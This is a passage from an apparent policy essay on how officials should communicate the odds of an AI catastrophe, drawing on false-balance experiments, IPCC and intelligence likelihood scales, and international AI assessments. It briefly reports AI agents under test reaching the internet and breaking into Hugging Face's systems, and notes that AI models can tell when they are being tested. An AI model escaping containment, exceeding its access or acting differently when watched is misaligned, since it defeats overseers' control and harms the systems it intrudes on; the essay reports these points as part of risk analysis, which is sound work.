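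The differences in raw scores look tiny. In the first film experiment, people who had seen the opposing reviews gave the good films an average of 88.4 out of 100, compared with 90.0 for people who hadn't. But in the last film experiment, Koehler also asked afterwards how much the critics had agreed in general, and people who had seen opposing reviews gave answers a full standard deviation lower. Their general impression was badly off even though their estimates for individual films were nearly right. Someone who hears a minister on the radio is much more likely to come away with a general impression than with an estimate.

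The participants earned 25 cents each and spent a few minutes on topics that few people feel strongly about, so the same numbers may not hold for a heated public argument. Koehler suspects that ordinary news has a bigger effect, because a filmed interview is vivid and the number of experts on each side is only background information. The effect could also be smaller, since people with firm opinions can dismiss experts they disagree with.

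### Whether a correction repairs the damage

In three experiments by Imundo and Rapp (2021), reading arguments against the scientific view of climate change made people think experts agreed less. This happened even when the consensus view appeared alongside the arguments, and regardless of the contrarian's expertise. People who then read a weight-of-evidence statement (a sentence saying how much evidence or expert support each side has) didn't show this drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the science than before. Northwestern University (2022) publicised the work as a warning about "bothsidesism" in journalism.

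I think this result is compatible with Koehler's, although his participants went wrong despite having a perfect weight-of-evidence statement. Koehler compared people who saw the numbers with people who saw both the numbers and the comments, so he measured the damage that remained after a correction. Nobody in his study saw the comments alone, so it can't show how much the numbers helped. The form of the statement may also matter. Imundo and Rapp used a written statement about what experts in general think, while Koehler used a table of percentages. He cites other researchers who found that figures on expert opinion worked better next to a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

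Inviting more guests from the majority side works less well. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) showed 887 people, mostly German students, a mock television debate about vaccination against a fictional disease. Some versions had three supporters of vaccination and three opponents, and others had five supporters and one opponent. Willingness to get vaccinated fell after the debate in all three experiments. Having five supporters did not reliably help, even when all five spoke.

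In the second and third experiments, some participants read a short warning explaining false balance before the debate. Their intention to get vaccinated fell less than other participants' did, but the warning explained only about 4 per cent of the remaining variation in one experiment and 2 per cent in the other. In the third experiment, it had no clear effect on general attitudes to the vaccine. A direct reply from a supporter of vaccination had a considerably larger effect, explaining 8 and 13 per cent of the variation in intentions.

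An official who hears a colleague say something false can do more good by answering than by staying silent. Schmid and Betsch (2019), in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, combined six experiments and found that leaving a science denier unanswered damaged people's attitudes and intentions. This is some evidence against silence as a form of positional neutrality. It is weaker evidence for AI, because a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe near zero isn't denying settled science. A weight-of-evidence statement seems a better model for AI, since an official can make one without calling anybody wrong.

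### Telling people that experts agree

Researchers have also tested messages that leave out the opposing voice and just tell people that scientists agree. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, a 2022 analysis, pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) covered 10,527 people on six continents. The table gives the effect of a single message in standard deviations.

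| What changed | 43 experiments | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|
| How many scientists people thought agreed | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| People's own belief in the facts | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry | Not pooled | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | Not pooled | No direct effect |

An effect of 0.47 means that about 68 per cent of people who saw the message gave a higher figure than the average person who didn't. An effect of 0.1 would make it 54 per cent, and no effect would make it 50. So the messages did a lot to correct people's idea of what scientists think, much less to change their own views, and almost nothing to change what they wanted governments to do. In the 27-country study, adding that 88 per cent of climate experts call the situation a crisis did not make the message more effective.

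Sander van der Linden, a psychologist who has studied this for years, calls perceived consensus a "gateway". He told PsyPost that learning of the consensus changes people's beliefs, which predict their support for action. Policy support could therefore change later and indirectly, but the effect on belief is already small, so the effect on policy support should be even smaller.

Climate consensus messages may annoy people who distrust the messenger. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) pooled 20 experiments with 19,200 people and found no evidence that the messages backfire among conservatives, even if they irritate them. The 27-country study found that the messages worked better on people who leaned right or had little trust in climate scientists, probably because those people started out further from the correct figure.

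On climate at least, these results show that telling people what experts think hardly changes which policies they support. This bears on the democratic case for keeping officials quiet, which rests on the fear that an official who announces the odds has more or less chosen the policy. I'd be careful about extending the finding to AI. Most people have heard about climate change for decades and have made up their minds, and the 27-country study found larger effects among people who hadn't heard the message before. A first official statement about the odds of an AI catastrophe would be new to nearly everybody, so it might change more minds.

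### What "due" impartiality means

British law requires broadcasters to be impartial, and the BBC took a while to work out how to apply this to science. In 2011 the BBC Trust, then its governing body, published a review by the geneticist Steve Jones. Jones praised much of the coverage but thought editors applied the impartiality rules too rigidly and so gave marginal opinions more attention than they deserved. The BBC began running workshops for its reporters, and by 2014 the Trust wanted them to find out "where the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and tell the audience, according to Koehler.

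In August 2017 Radio 4's *Today* programme interviewed Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor who opposed urgent action on climate change. He falsely claimed that average global temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade, and the presenter did not challenge the claim. In 2018 the broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, ruled that the BBC had broken Ofcom's accuracy rule, under which a broadcaster can't excuse a false statement by also interviewing someone who disagrees. Later that year the BBC told its journalists that they did not need a climate denier to balance a discussion, and compared the practice to inviting someone to deny a football result.

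The rules require "due" impartiality, which Ofcom's code defines as impartiality "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme". The code says this doesn't mean giving every view equal time. A debate about whether to raise income tax or what to do about global warming needs to give both sides roughly equal time, but a report on whether the Earth is warming doesn't.

This is close to the distinction between facts and values that officials already need. Under a similar standard, AISI could mention that Yann LeCun puts the risk near zero and Roman Yampolskiy puts it near certainty, then spend most of its time on the estimates in between. But someone has to judge where the weight of opinion lies. Climate reporters could rely on the UN's climate panel, which exists to assess the research. Officials talking about AI have to rely on surveys whose authors criticise each other's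 methods, and they should say so.

A government agency can also create false balance without quoting anybody. Until November 2025, the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, said that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. The agency then changed the site to say that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism", according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center notes that the page also accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link.

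The new sentence is hard to refute because no number of studies can completely rule out a possibility. You could write the same thing about almost any harmless product. Many people were also open to the possibility. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025) reports that 63 per cent of adults had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, and that most people were unsure whether it was true.

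A sceptic about AI risk could say that AISI's directors used the same trick when they wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The wording is similar, but researchers have spent decades searching for a link between vaccines and autism in large studies and haven't found one, whereas nobody has been able to test safety techniques on systems that don't exist yet. An official who says "not ruled out" or "no evidence" about AI should also say how hard anyone has looked, because the phrases mean little without that information.

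### Why AI is a different problem

One of Koehler's results could help defenders of neutral officials. Economists were split on the minimum wage, and hearing one from each side did little to distort anyone's view of expert opinion. If experts on AI catastrophe are also split, quoting one from each side may be accurate.

Giving both sides equal weight can mislead an audience about catastrophic risk. It would be fair if experts were split about evenly between two answers, but they are estimating a probability, and most of their estimates lie between the extremes that make good quotes. If a minister tells an interviewer that one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent and another puts it at zero, a listener who splits the difference arrives at 45 per cent. That is nine times the 5 per cent given by the median researcher in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

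Another listener hears the same two numbers and concludes that if experts can't agree whether the risk is nearly certain or non-existent, then nobody knows anything and there is no reason to worry. She treats the risk as zero, which is also far from what most researchers said. The same sentence has misled the two listeners in opposite directions, and both think they heard a balanced account.

Replacing experts' probability estimates with a yes and a no is worse, because it leaves out the middle of the field. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent thinks it probably won't happen, but may also think the risk is alarmingly high. She can't speak for "AI will kill us" or for "AI is safe", so a programme that books one guest for each leaves out views like hers. A minister who says that some experts fear extinction and others dismiss it also leaves them out.

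"Experts disagree" avoids these errors because it gives no numbers. But it leaves out that many of the estimates are far above the level of risk that governments tolerate elsewhere, which most people would want to know. In its 2001 guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years, or about 2 per cent per century. In the version of AI Impacts' question with a 100-year limit, the median answer was 5 per cent, for an outcome as bad as human extinction.

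The comparison isn't exact, because the limit for accidents applies to a single industrial site, where engineers can often work from records of valve and tank failures, while a survey answer about AI is a much rougher estimate. AI might also bring benefits that no chemical plant could, and people may reasonably accept more risk for them. But the roughness of the estimate is an odd reason to be less careful. If the operator of a chemical plant told inspectors that its engineers disagreed about whether the chance of an explosion was 1 per cent or 20 per cent, the inspectors would be unlikely to let the plant keep running while the engineers argued.

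Ordinary false balance also occurs with AI, because an unsettled question can still have answers that few experts accept. At least half of the researchers who took the AI Impacts survey put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent or more, so an official who presents "it's a hoax" as one of two equal schools of thought gives a fringe position too much weight. The same is true of presenting near-certain doom that way. A weight-of-evidence statement for AI would show listeners how experts disagree by describing the spread of their views, for example: "In a 2023 survey about half of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent or more, very few think it's certain, and the survey had a low response rate."

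An official should check the middle clause in that example, about certainty, against the raw answers before saying it. Otherwise the official would be inventing a consensus to sound balanced.

### What happens when people hear about AI risk

Some critics think that officials shouldn't raise catastrophic risk because it draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive", and the US government's AI advisers gave a similar warning that autumn. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for this distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

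Some participants read five headlines with short summaries about AI threatening humanity, others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others read five about benefits. A control group read none. The headlines about threats to humanity raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge that this question may have mixed up how likely a disaster is with how much damage it would do, so they asked about the two separately in the later experiments.

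The experiments found no consistent sign that reading frightening headlines made people care less about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. In all groups, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones. The experiments measured opinions straight after reading, so they don't show whether months of news about extinction would crowd out other concerns, or how it would affect a government's attention or budget. Still, there is little evidence that officials need to keep quiet about catastrophe to protect public concern about bias and job losses.

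*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers a longer and more persuasive message. In March 2026, Harvard physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk Soares gave about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

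About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this was a move of only one of the seven ranges the survey offered. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people didn't change their answer.

After an hour with one persuasive speaker, the people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 newcomers, who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered it. The two groups had given similar estimates before the talk, so the gap between them opened during the event. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience.

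The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an apocalyptic title and started out ten times as worried as the median AI researcher. The survey had no control group, one of its two authors was the speaker, and respondents had to assume that companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Some people may have felt they ought to be more worried after listening politely for an hour. Although Kestin raised objections, nobody on the stage was there to argue the other side. Even so, the study is decent evidence that a single event can shift beginners' estimates, though it provides no evidence about whether the new estimates were better than the old ones.

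Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy groups, make a different complaint, that talk of extinction has not produced sustained public pressure. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners should talk about jobs, but an official who owes the public an accurate account can't choose which risk to describe by how many people it will alarm.

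Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Kestin and Soares tested the answers that officials actually give. You could adapt Koehler's design to do this by randomly giving people one of three statements: "experts disagree", a quotation from an expert who puts the risk at 90 per cent beside one from an expert who puts it at zero, or the full spread of estimates from a survey. You would then ask them what share of researchers put the risk above 10 per cent, and see which group's answers were most accurate. Koehler's 402 participants cost him about a hundred dollars in total, so a government department could test quite cheaply how its press lines affect people.

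## Stating likelihood and confidence in fixed terms

An official can only take a position on how likely a catastrophe is if listeners know what the official's words mean. Often even the people who wrote the words disagree about their meaning. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that produced the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

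The usual remedy is calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary in which each term, such as "likely", stands for a published probability range. The best-known version belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. The IPCC regularly takes positions on facts while staying neutral on policy, as an AI official needs to do.

### The climate panel's rules

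The IPCC's governing principles require its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", and its members usually describe their work as relevant to policy without prescribing it. Authors can tell governments how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide would cause and what it would cost to emit less, but they don't tell them to emit less.

This neutrality doesn't extend to the science. In 2021 the IPCC called it "unequivocal" that people have warmed the planet. An official who told the public only that scientists hold a range of views would not be following the IPCC's example.

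*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a vocabulary that separates confidence from likelihood.

Chapter authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose a confidence level of very low, low, medium, high or very high. No formula sets the level, but more evidence or more agreement should raise it. Confidence isn't a probability, so authors can have high confidence that something is unlikely.

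Likelihood is a probability, and the IPCC has a word for each range. Authors use the terms marked with an asterisk only occasionally.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | Over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
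| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 3 per cent chance is unlikely, very unlikely and extremely unlikely at once. Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the boundaries as fuzzy and prefer authors to give the actual range, such as 90 to 95 per cent, when they know enough to do so.

Authors are supposed to have high or very high confidence before they give an event a likelihood. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should write exactly that and explain why. They shouldn't write "about as likely as not" when they mean they don't know.

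These rules are awkward to apply to AI. Several groups have independently found that AI models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, so an author could probably state that claim with high confidence. But the evidence on whether people will lose control of AI systems by 2040 is limited and experts disagree, so an author who followed the rules strictly would write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no likelihood.

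But in the same guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that risk depends on consequences as well as probability, so information about improbable outcomes "can be especially important". They want numbers for these outcomes where possible. They also encourage formal methods of collecting expert judgement. When one finding depends on another, they suggest rating the cause and the effect separately. This suits high-consequence outcomes where the cause is doubtful but the effect would be fairly certain if the cause occurred.

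### Showing the working

Every key finding needs a "traceable account", a description in the chapter of the evidence and agreement behind it, including any assumptions. An error in the IPCC's 2007 assessment showed why this matters. One chapter said the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if they kept shrinking at the same rate. The likelihood wording made the claim sound more scientific, but the date came from a campaign group's report with no proper research behind it. The IPCC admitted the mistake in 2010.

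Later that year, the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures and complained that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements too vague to be wrong. Mastrandrea and colleagues responded by asking for findings general enough to fit the evidence "but not so general that they lose substantive meaning". Many official statements about AI are too general to meet that standard.

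They also worried that people in a meeting tend to converge on one estimate and become too sure of it, or stay too close to the number in the last report. One fix is for everyone to write down their own estimate before the discussion starts. People also react worse to a 10 per cent chance of dying than to a 90 per cent chance of surviving, so another piece of advice is to consider giving both figures.

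Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, noted that the IPCC had not updated the vocabulary since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently and that the difference between its scales remained unclear. The IPCC kept it for its sixth assessment and doesn't appear to have replaced it for the seventh, which is still at an early stage. Experts had from 10 August to 2 October 2026 to review the first draft of the volume on physical science, in the first of several rounds of review (IPCC, 2026).

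### Outcomes that nobody understands well

A method that rewards agreement can leave out whatever scientists can't agree on. In 2007 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists couldn't model it well. The report stated this omission, but anyone who quoted the 59 centimetres without it wrongly presented that figure as a maximum. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues complained in the journal Science that year that the search for consensus was hiding the outcomes policymakers most needed to know about.

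The sixth assessment did better. It used the phrase "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes" for events whose probability is either low or not well known. It gave a likely range for sea level rise under each emissions scenario, spanning about 0.3 to 1 metre overall by 2100. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out with very high emissions, and marked this as low confidence. That sentence is much more useful to engineers planning a city's flood barrier than "limited evidence, low agreement" would have been.

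You can be unsure whether an event will happen and still be fairly sure what it would cause. The same report states with medium confidence that the Atlantic currents that warm Europe will not collapse abruptly before 2100. It also states that a collapse, if it happened, would very likely cause abrupt shifts in regional weather.

"Could not be ruled out" is still a weak phrase because it gives no likelihood. The 2-metre figure was useful because it showed how bad things might get. With AI, people already know how bad extinction would be and need to know how likely it is.

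Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues made a broader complaint in 2013. They compared climate scientists' predictions with what had happened since and argued that the scientists had tended to understate the changes. They called this habit "erring on the side of least drama" and blamed it on the profession's values of restraint and detachment, which make alarming claims seem less scientific than dull ones.

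This doesn't hold everywhere. The IPCC's projections of global temperature have been about right, and the Himalayan mistake was a dramatic overstatement. Still, the habit could affect a government AI institute. A scientist there who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent knows that saying "we can't exclude it" will cause no trouble, while saying "15 per cent" will make the front page. Having scientists write down their own estimates before a meeting would reduce pressure from colleagues, but not from newspapers.

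### What readers think the words mean

In 2009, David Budescu and his colleagues tested how members of the public interpreted the IPCC's likelihood terms, using sentences from its 2007 assessment. People took the terms to be less extreme than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as well under 90 per cent and "very unlikely" as well over 10 per cent. Their readings also varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change.

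In 2014 Budescu's team reported a much larger version of the study, covering 24 countries and 17 languages, and found a very similar pattern. In both studies people came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers stood beside the words in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90 per cent)". Publishing the scale in a separate table helps less, presumably because few people look at it.

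The severity of an outcome also affects how people interpret likelihood terms, so a term that works for rainfall may not work for extinction. Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people assigned a higher probability to the same phrase when it described a severe event than when it described a mild one. But an earlier experiment by Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag, which Mastrandrea and colleagues cite, suggests that people may also underestimate the risk. People expect speakers to use stronger words for worse events, as a weather forecaster might for a hurricane, so they discount a strong word about a disaster as exaggeration. The IPCC doesn't strengthen its words in this way, so readers who allow for exaggeration will underestimate the risk.

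The Norwegian psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found that some phrases direct attention to an event happening and others to it not happening, even when people assign the phrases about the same probability. In their 1999 experiments, people were much more willing to recommend a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would help than when told it was "quite uncertain" that it would.

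"A small but real chance of extinction" and "extinction is very unlikely" could both describe a 5 per cent probability. Even if the scale permits both phrases, an official who picks one steers the audience towards worry or calm much more than an official who gives only the number.

### How intelligence agencies do it

Intelligence analysts have a problem closer to AISI's, since they must judge one-off events from thin and partly secret evidence. The US sets out a fixed vocabulary in a directive to all its intelligence agencies, and the UK now has one called the probability yardstick.

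| UK term | Range | US term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

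Institutions define these terms differently. US and British intelligence analysts call an event with a 60 per cent chance "likely", while the IPCC calls it "about as likely as not". The British scale also has gaps, so it has no term for a 7 per cent chance. An official who uses any of these scales has to print its numbers, or readers will guess which scale it is.

The American directive bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" could mean that the evidence is poor or that the analysts doubt there will be an attack.

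Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) already applies the yardstick to AI. In 2025 it judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of hacking more effective up to 2027, and so increase the frequency and intensity of attacks. Readers can check that judgement against events, and it has held up so far. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that there had been more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months, The Straits Times reported.

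The NCSC also judged in 2025 that fully automated, advanced attacks were "unlikely" before 2027. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a 25 to 35 per cent chance.

The NCSC has recently said that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. As reported, that advice includes no probability. It may be sound, but a hospital manager with a limited budget can't tell whether the agency expects an attack or only wants people to be ready for one.

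The closest precedent for an official judgement on a question as uncertain as AI catastrophe may be the US intelligence assessment of the origin of Covid-19. The agencies disagreed, and the government published their disagreement. In 2021 four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned, with low confidence, towards natural exposure to an infected animal. One agency favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and others could not decide. The CIA was undecided until January 2025, when it judged with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely.

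An office can publish a position on a question where the evidence is poor, admit that it's poor, and show how colleagues elsewhere differ. But people often drop the words "low confidence" when they repeat a judgement, and many now believe the CIA says without qualification that COVID-19 came from a lab leak.

### A 5 per cent chance of extinction

The median researcher in AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5 per cent. On the IPCC's scale that is "very unlikely", or arguably "extremely unlikely". British intelligence analysts would call it a "remote chance", while for American analysts it would fall on the line between "very unlikely" and "almost no chance".

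These terms are all accurate, but they would give most people the wrong idea. In everyday speech, people call something "very unlikely" to mean that there's no need to plan for it, and nobody would think that about a 5 per cent chance of everyone dying.

On the IPCC's scale, every probability of 1 per cent or less is "exceptionally unlikely". For a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive, a probability of one in 100 means 80 million expected deaths, and one in a billion means eight. Yann LeCun's estimate of under 0.01 per cent would get the same label as an estimate nearly a hundred times higher. The American scale starts at 1 per cent, so on a strict reading it covers neither estimate.

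The IPCC's scale suits questions like whether a trend in rainfall is real, where it hardly matters whether the chance of being wrong is 0.5 or 0.05 per cent. People who plan for disasters need finer divisions at the low end. The UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies to prepare for, divides likelihood into five bands: under 0.2 per cent, 0.2 to 1, 1 to 5, 5 to 25, and over 25. It plots each danger by likelihood and impact. If AI had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over the few years that the register looks ahead, it would sit on the boundary between the third and fourth bands for likelihood and at the top for impact. A civil servant reading the chart would see it as a risk that needs attention now.

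The experiments suggest that readers may instead end up more worried than the official intended, if they already take "very unlikely" to mean far more than 10 per cent, and higher still for severe events. But relying on two errors to cancel out is a poor communication strategy, and they wouldn't cancel out equally for everyone. Teigen and Brun's results also suggest that people can give a word a fairly high number and still treat it as a reason not to act.

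An office that works on AI catastrophe should probably state small probabilities as numbers alone, without likelihood terms. A range such as "between 1 and 10 per cent" is short enough to use in a radio interview.

### What the international AI assessments do

Two international bodies already assess AI for governments. The climate panel is an obvious model for both, but neither has adopted anything like its likelihood scale.

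The older report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), grew out of the Bletchley summit. Over 100 experts advised on it, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations. AISI provides part of the secretariat, and Kanishka Narayan wrote one of the forewords.

The writers describe loss of control as a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". They write that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention. Much like British officials in 2023, they report this disagreement without saying what proportion of experts holds each view.

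Officials are more useful when they explain the disagreement. Experts differ over what AI systems will be able to do, whether the systems will tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, and whether people will deploy them where they can do damage. All three would have to go wrong for people to lose control. An official could estimate each one separately, as the IPCC's guidance suggests, so the public could see where experts disagree.

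In February 2026, Bengio and his colleagues also stated flatly that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. Their evidence stopped at the start of December 2025, so the statement could soon be outdated, and an official who quotes it now should give the date.

They did print numbers for AI progress, reporting that AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20 per cent that six years of progress would happen in two, while superforecasters gave 8 per cent. But they used only the word "plausible" for all four scenarios of how capable AI might be by 2030, which range from a standstill to systems that match people at mental work.

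One of the forecasts they printed shows how numbers let readers check a prediction against results in a way that the word "plausible" does not. Experts gave AI an even chance of scoring 75 per cent by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. By the first half of 2026, the best score was 88 per cent on a wider set of FrontierMath problems that included harder ones, so the experts were too cautious by about four years.

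The writers may have given no odds for loss of control because they and their advisers were unlikely to agree on a figure. Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group, and the senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan, Thomas Dietterich and Geoffrey Hinton. Kapoor and Narayanan think such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, while Hinton says 10 to 20 per cent. Even without agreement, they could have published how many of them held each view.

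The UN has its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose 40 members come from every region. The General Assembly set it up in 2025, and like the IPCC it is supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Its first report, published in July, represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The panel sensibly defines balance as weighing the evidence without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism, which is very different from giving both sides equal time.

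The panel was vague about catastrophe, writing that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It was much more specific about economics. It gave a low forecast of AI's effect on productivity, under 1 per cent over ten years, and middle forecasts of 5 to 7 per cent more output. It also described a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold, and cited the median from a large survey of economists and forecasters. Economic forecasts about AI are not very reliable, and the panel said that they differ by a factor of ten. It seems to have decided that readers could cope with uncertain numbers about growth but not about disaster, although similar surveys exist for both.

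The panel returned to the subject in September after AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The press notice, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), explains that the panel doesn't predict severe loss of control, and doesn't treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This is good wording for officials to borrow because it helps keep listeners from taking experts' uncertainty to mean that everything is fine. But it doesn't indicate whether the likelihood of severe loss of control is nearer to 1 per cent or 50.

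Staying neutral on policy was also difficult. In the same notice, panel member Qinghua Lu said that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", which sounds like a recommendation. The panel, itself a UN body, had also expressed a policy view in the July report when it called a UN-based forum for dialogue on AI a "promising option".

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel chose the wrong incident to start with, treated a company's failure of oversight as a mystery about AI's goals, and paid too little attention to corporate liability. No choice of terms could resolve that objection. They also criticize the panel's opacity. The panel can reply that it named neglected basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but the critics are right that choosing what to assess has political effects.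 An office could be careful about every likelihood it publishes and still bias the debate by estimating only the dangers that interest it.

Before the panel's first report appeared, Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator, described the underlying tension in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In his account, governments need assessments that take account of politics, scientists need freedom from politics, and institutions that fail to balance the two wither. Leaving out the odds of catastrophe may help the panel keep its 40 members from competing countries together.

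### Rewriting AISI's warning

The directors' sentence to Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", is better than most official statements on AI but falls well short of the IPCC's standard. It doesn't say how likely this is or by when it might happen, and it doesn't define the "current course" that would lead there. Its description of severity, "potentially significant consequences for harm", could apply to a large data breach or to extinction. A reader trying to judge how worried to be would learn only that the directors' confidence was low.

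A strict follower of the 2010 guidance might cut the sentence down to "limited evidence, low agreement", which is honest but nearly useless to a prime minister. It makes more sense to give a figure and label it low confidence, as the IPCC did for ice sheets. Here is how the directors might have put it. Every number, including the staff vote, is invented for illustration.

> If companies keep automating AI research at the current pace, we think there is a 70 to 90 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 at least one of them will be producing new models faster than anyone can properly check them. We have medium confidence in this. If that happens, we think there is a 2 to 10 per cent chance that by 2040 people permanently lose control of AI systems, which could kill most or all of us. We have low confidence in this, because the evidence is limited and our experts disagree. Of our 20 senior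 scientists, six put the chance below 1 per cent and five put it above 20 per cent.

Multiplying the low ends gives a 1.4 per cent chance of both things happening (0.7 × 0.02), and multiplying the high ends gives 9 per cent (0.9 × 0.1). These figures leave out any route to disaster that doesn't start with companies outrunning their own checks, so the total risk would be somewhat higher.

The rewrite recommends no policy, and by the end of 2028 the public could find out whether the institute was wrong about the first step. If next year's figures were different, the public would know that the scientists had changed their minds and could ask why. The institute would have to publish a traceable account with the rewrite, giving the evidence for each step and explaining how the staff arrived at their estimates.

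Publishing figures would have drawbacks. Newspapers would print "9 per cent chance of losing control" and leave out the confidence level, as happened with Covid. AISI's first figure would also influence all the later ones, since its staff would be reluctant to move far from it. And the numbers would look more solid than they are, because "2 to 10 per cent" looks the same whether it comes from a century of records or from 20 people writing down their estimates.

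Asking staff to write their estimates separately, and publishing the spread each time, would reduce the second problem. A wider range would help with the third. If AISI's scientists thought the chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 30 per cent, the directors should say so. That range would look embarrassing in a letter to the prime minister, but it would be more informative than the word "could".

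## How central banks speak when their words move markets

A central bank's forecast of inflation can change inflation. If workers and shopkeepers expect prices to rise by 2 per cent next year, they ask for pay and set prices to match, and prices rise by about 2 per cent. If they expect 8 per cent, prices can rise by about 8 per cent for the same reason. Ben Bernanke, who ran the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, gives the danger of such a self-fulfilling spiral as one reason for central banks to explain themselves (Bernanke 2024, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*).

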